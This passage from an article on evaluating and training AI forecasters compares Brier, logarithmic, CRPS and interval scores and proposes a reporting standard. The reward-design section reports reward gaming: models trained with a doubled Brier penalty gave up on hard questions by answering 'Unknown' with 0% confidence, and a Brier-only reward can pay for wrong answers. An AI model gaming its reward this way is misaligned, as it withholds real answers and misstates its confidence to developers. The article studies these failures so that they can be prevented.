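Model rankings can conflict even when every score is proper. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests models on simulated worlds, using a Brier score for mid-range probabilities and a logarithmic score for rare outcomes. At the longest horizon, the two rankings of seven models are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.82. Claude Sonnet 5 ranks last on the Brier score and first on the logarithmic score. The two rankings use different questions as well as different scores, so it's unclear which causes the reversal, but a user who cares about rare disasters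 would still choose a different model from one who doesn't. On the benchmark's continuous questions about the strategy game FreeCiv, no model achieves a better CRPS than a baseline built from typical past changes, which a ranking of the models alone would not show.

ECE is a poor choice for ranking forecasters. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never raises its ECE (in the version without bins), whatever the outcomes. Their alternative squares the total gap in each bin, like the truthful measure of Lu and colleagues, but averages the result over every possible boundary between two bins. This removes the need to choose a number of bins, but evaluators must still choose a tolerance band for numerical answers.

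### What happens when the criterion becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Any difference between the score and what the developer wants then affects the model itself.

*Tolerance bands.* The study of New York transit delays, *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?*, compared two rewards for a forecast with error *e*. One gave 1 point inside a band of *δ* minutes and 0 outside. The other gave partial credit inside the band:

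$$\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\left(\frac{e}{\delta}\right)^{\alpha}\right).$$

Training with the all-or-nothing reward was unstable and made the forecasts worse. One likely reason is that a model learns nothing from a question when all its answers get the same score. With partial credit, the share of forecasts within five minutes was 35% higher than with the strongest baseline, but conventional regression models still had lower average errors. The delays have a median of 13 minutes and a mean of 43, so a model rewarded for close forecasts does best near the common short delays and makes large errors on the long ones. The forecasts didn't include confidence levels, so the effect on calibration is unknown.

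How quickly partial credit falls as error grows also matters. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) trains models to read values from charts with a reward of (1 − *d*/0.02)², where *d* is the relative error, and bases the 2% limit on human performance. This reward falls fastest for small errors, although the paper describes the slope there as gentle. An error of 1%, halfway to the limit, loses three quarters of the credit, whereas the transit reward with *α* = 2 would lose only one quarter halfway to its own limit.

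Partial credit can also hide a decline in exact accuracy. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's partial-credit reward held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Training a model only to be correct doesn't reward it for reporting low confidence, while training it only on the Brier score can reward wrong answers, as in the silver-question trick. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combined the two by giving a point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested several such combinations. The table shows the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on questions about supplied texts after the researchers had removed some of the texts.

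| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus the Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Correctness alone produced the most overconfident models. Subtracting the Brier score once greatly improved calibration at little cost in accuracy. Subtracting it twice went wrong for a reason that the arithmetic makes clear. If the answer is right with probability *p* and the model honestly reports *p*, a Brier weight of *k* gives an expected reward of

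$$p-k\,p(1-p).$$

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0. For *k* = 1, the reward for an honest answer is *p*², which is never below 0. For *k* = 2, it is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so giving up gets a higher reward on hard questions. Some of the trained models did answer "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

Tan and colleagues studied only questions with right-or-wrong answers. For a numerical forecast, *p* depends on the width of the band. A narrow band puts *p* below 50% for most questions, and giving up is then worthwhile if *k* = 2. Even with *k* = 1, the model would learn to report the centre of its likeliest band and a confidence that applies only to bands of that width.

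*CRPS.* *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's repeated answers as a forecast distribution. Each answer's reward is the amount by which including it improves the CRPS of the whole set. If the truth is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8, then 4 and 8 each earn 0.36 and 3 earns 0.11. Squared error would rank 8 last, but CRPS rewards it for being the only answer above the truth. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on predicting the running time and memory use of code, followed by its average interval error over five datasets that also include chemical properties.

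| Training | Rank correlation, running time | Rank correlation, memory | Gap from 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the correct numbers | 0.61 | 0.93 | 15 points |
| Squared-error reward | 0.60 | 0.92 | 42 points |
| CRPS reward | 0.66 | 0.96 | 3 points |

Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so a 42-point average gap must come mostly from intervals that are too narrow. Squared error should produce such intervals, since it rewards giving the same answer every time. The gaps remained after Park and colleagues rescaled every method's spread, perhaps because rescaling cannot widen a set of identical answers. These tasks involve estimates rather than future events, but they show that a distribution score can improve accuracy and calibration together.

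Khan and colleagues had less success with CRPS. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to forecast program speeds with three rewards.

| Reward | Change in ECE | Change in average error | Change in speedup recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bin only | −0.031 | +0.118 | −1.3 points |
| Correct bin plus CRPS term | −0.025 | +0.100 | −1.1 points |
| Correct bin plus Brier term | −0.106 | +0.130 | +2.1 points |

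Every reward lowered the ECE (from 0.441) and raised the average error, which Khan and colleagues calculate from the most likely bin. They were surprised that the Brier term beat CRPS, which gives credit for near misses. Scale may be part of the explanation. A forecast that puts all its probability one bin away from the truth loses a full point under their Brier term but only 1/7 of a point under their CRPS term, so CRPS added little to the reward for a correct bin. The ECE also counts only exact bins, which the Brier term trains for. The changes in speedup are weak evidence either way, because the untrained model's result had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between repeats.

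*Interval scores.* Nobody seems to have published a study that trains a language model with an interval score. The nearest example, *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026), trains a model for data tables and adds terms for width, coverage and tails to a weighted interval score. The interval score already balances width against misses, so extra terms can change which interval gets the best reward.

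### The case for bands and the case for proper scores

Readers understand tolerance bands immediately, which was the main argument for FluSight's score, and one absurd answer can't ruin a system's average. Bands also require only a point estimate and a confidence, which are easy to collect even from people or models that handle distributions badly.

The case for proper scores is stronger in ranking and training, because systems and their developers adapt to the criterion and a proper score gives them no reason to misreport. Their weaknesses are also easier to fix. The weighted interval score and CRPS limit the penalty for a confident miss, and an evaluator who has a reasonably detailed forecast distribution can still publish the probability for any band. The distribution can't be recovered from a point forecast with a confidence for one band.

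A tolerance band makes sense as the main criterion when the answer has a settled value or when the harm from an error jumps at a threshold rather than growing with the size of the error. Otherwise, it works better as an easy-to-read supplement to a proper scoring rule.

### A reporting standard

1. Fix the correctness rule before seeing any results, and say whether its width comes from measurement noise, the cost of an error or convention.
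2. Put the rule in the prompt. For a point forecast, name the band and its unit. For an interval, name the two quantiles. For a statistic that gets revised, name the release that will settle the question.
3. Vary the width of the band, as JevBench does with its tolerance, publish the hit-rate curve, and mark the width that the stated confidences refer to.
4. Report coverage together with a proper score, and give the same figures for a simple baseline. Count refusals and invalid answers.
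5. Give the uncertainty of each score and of the differences between systems. Resample questions about the same event as a group, because their errors aren't independent.
6. Release every forecast, stated confidence and outcome in raw form, so that someone with different costs can rescore them.
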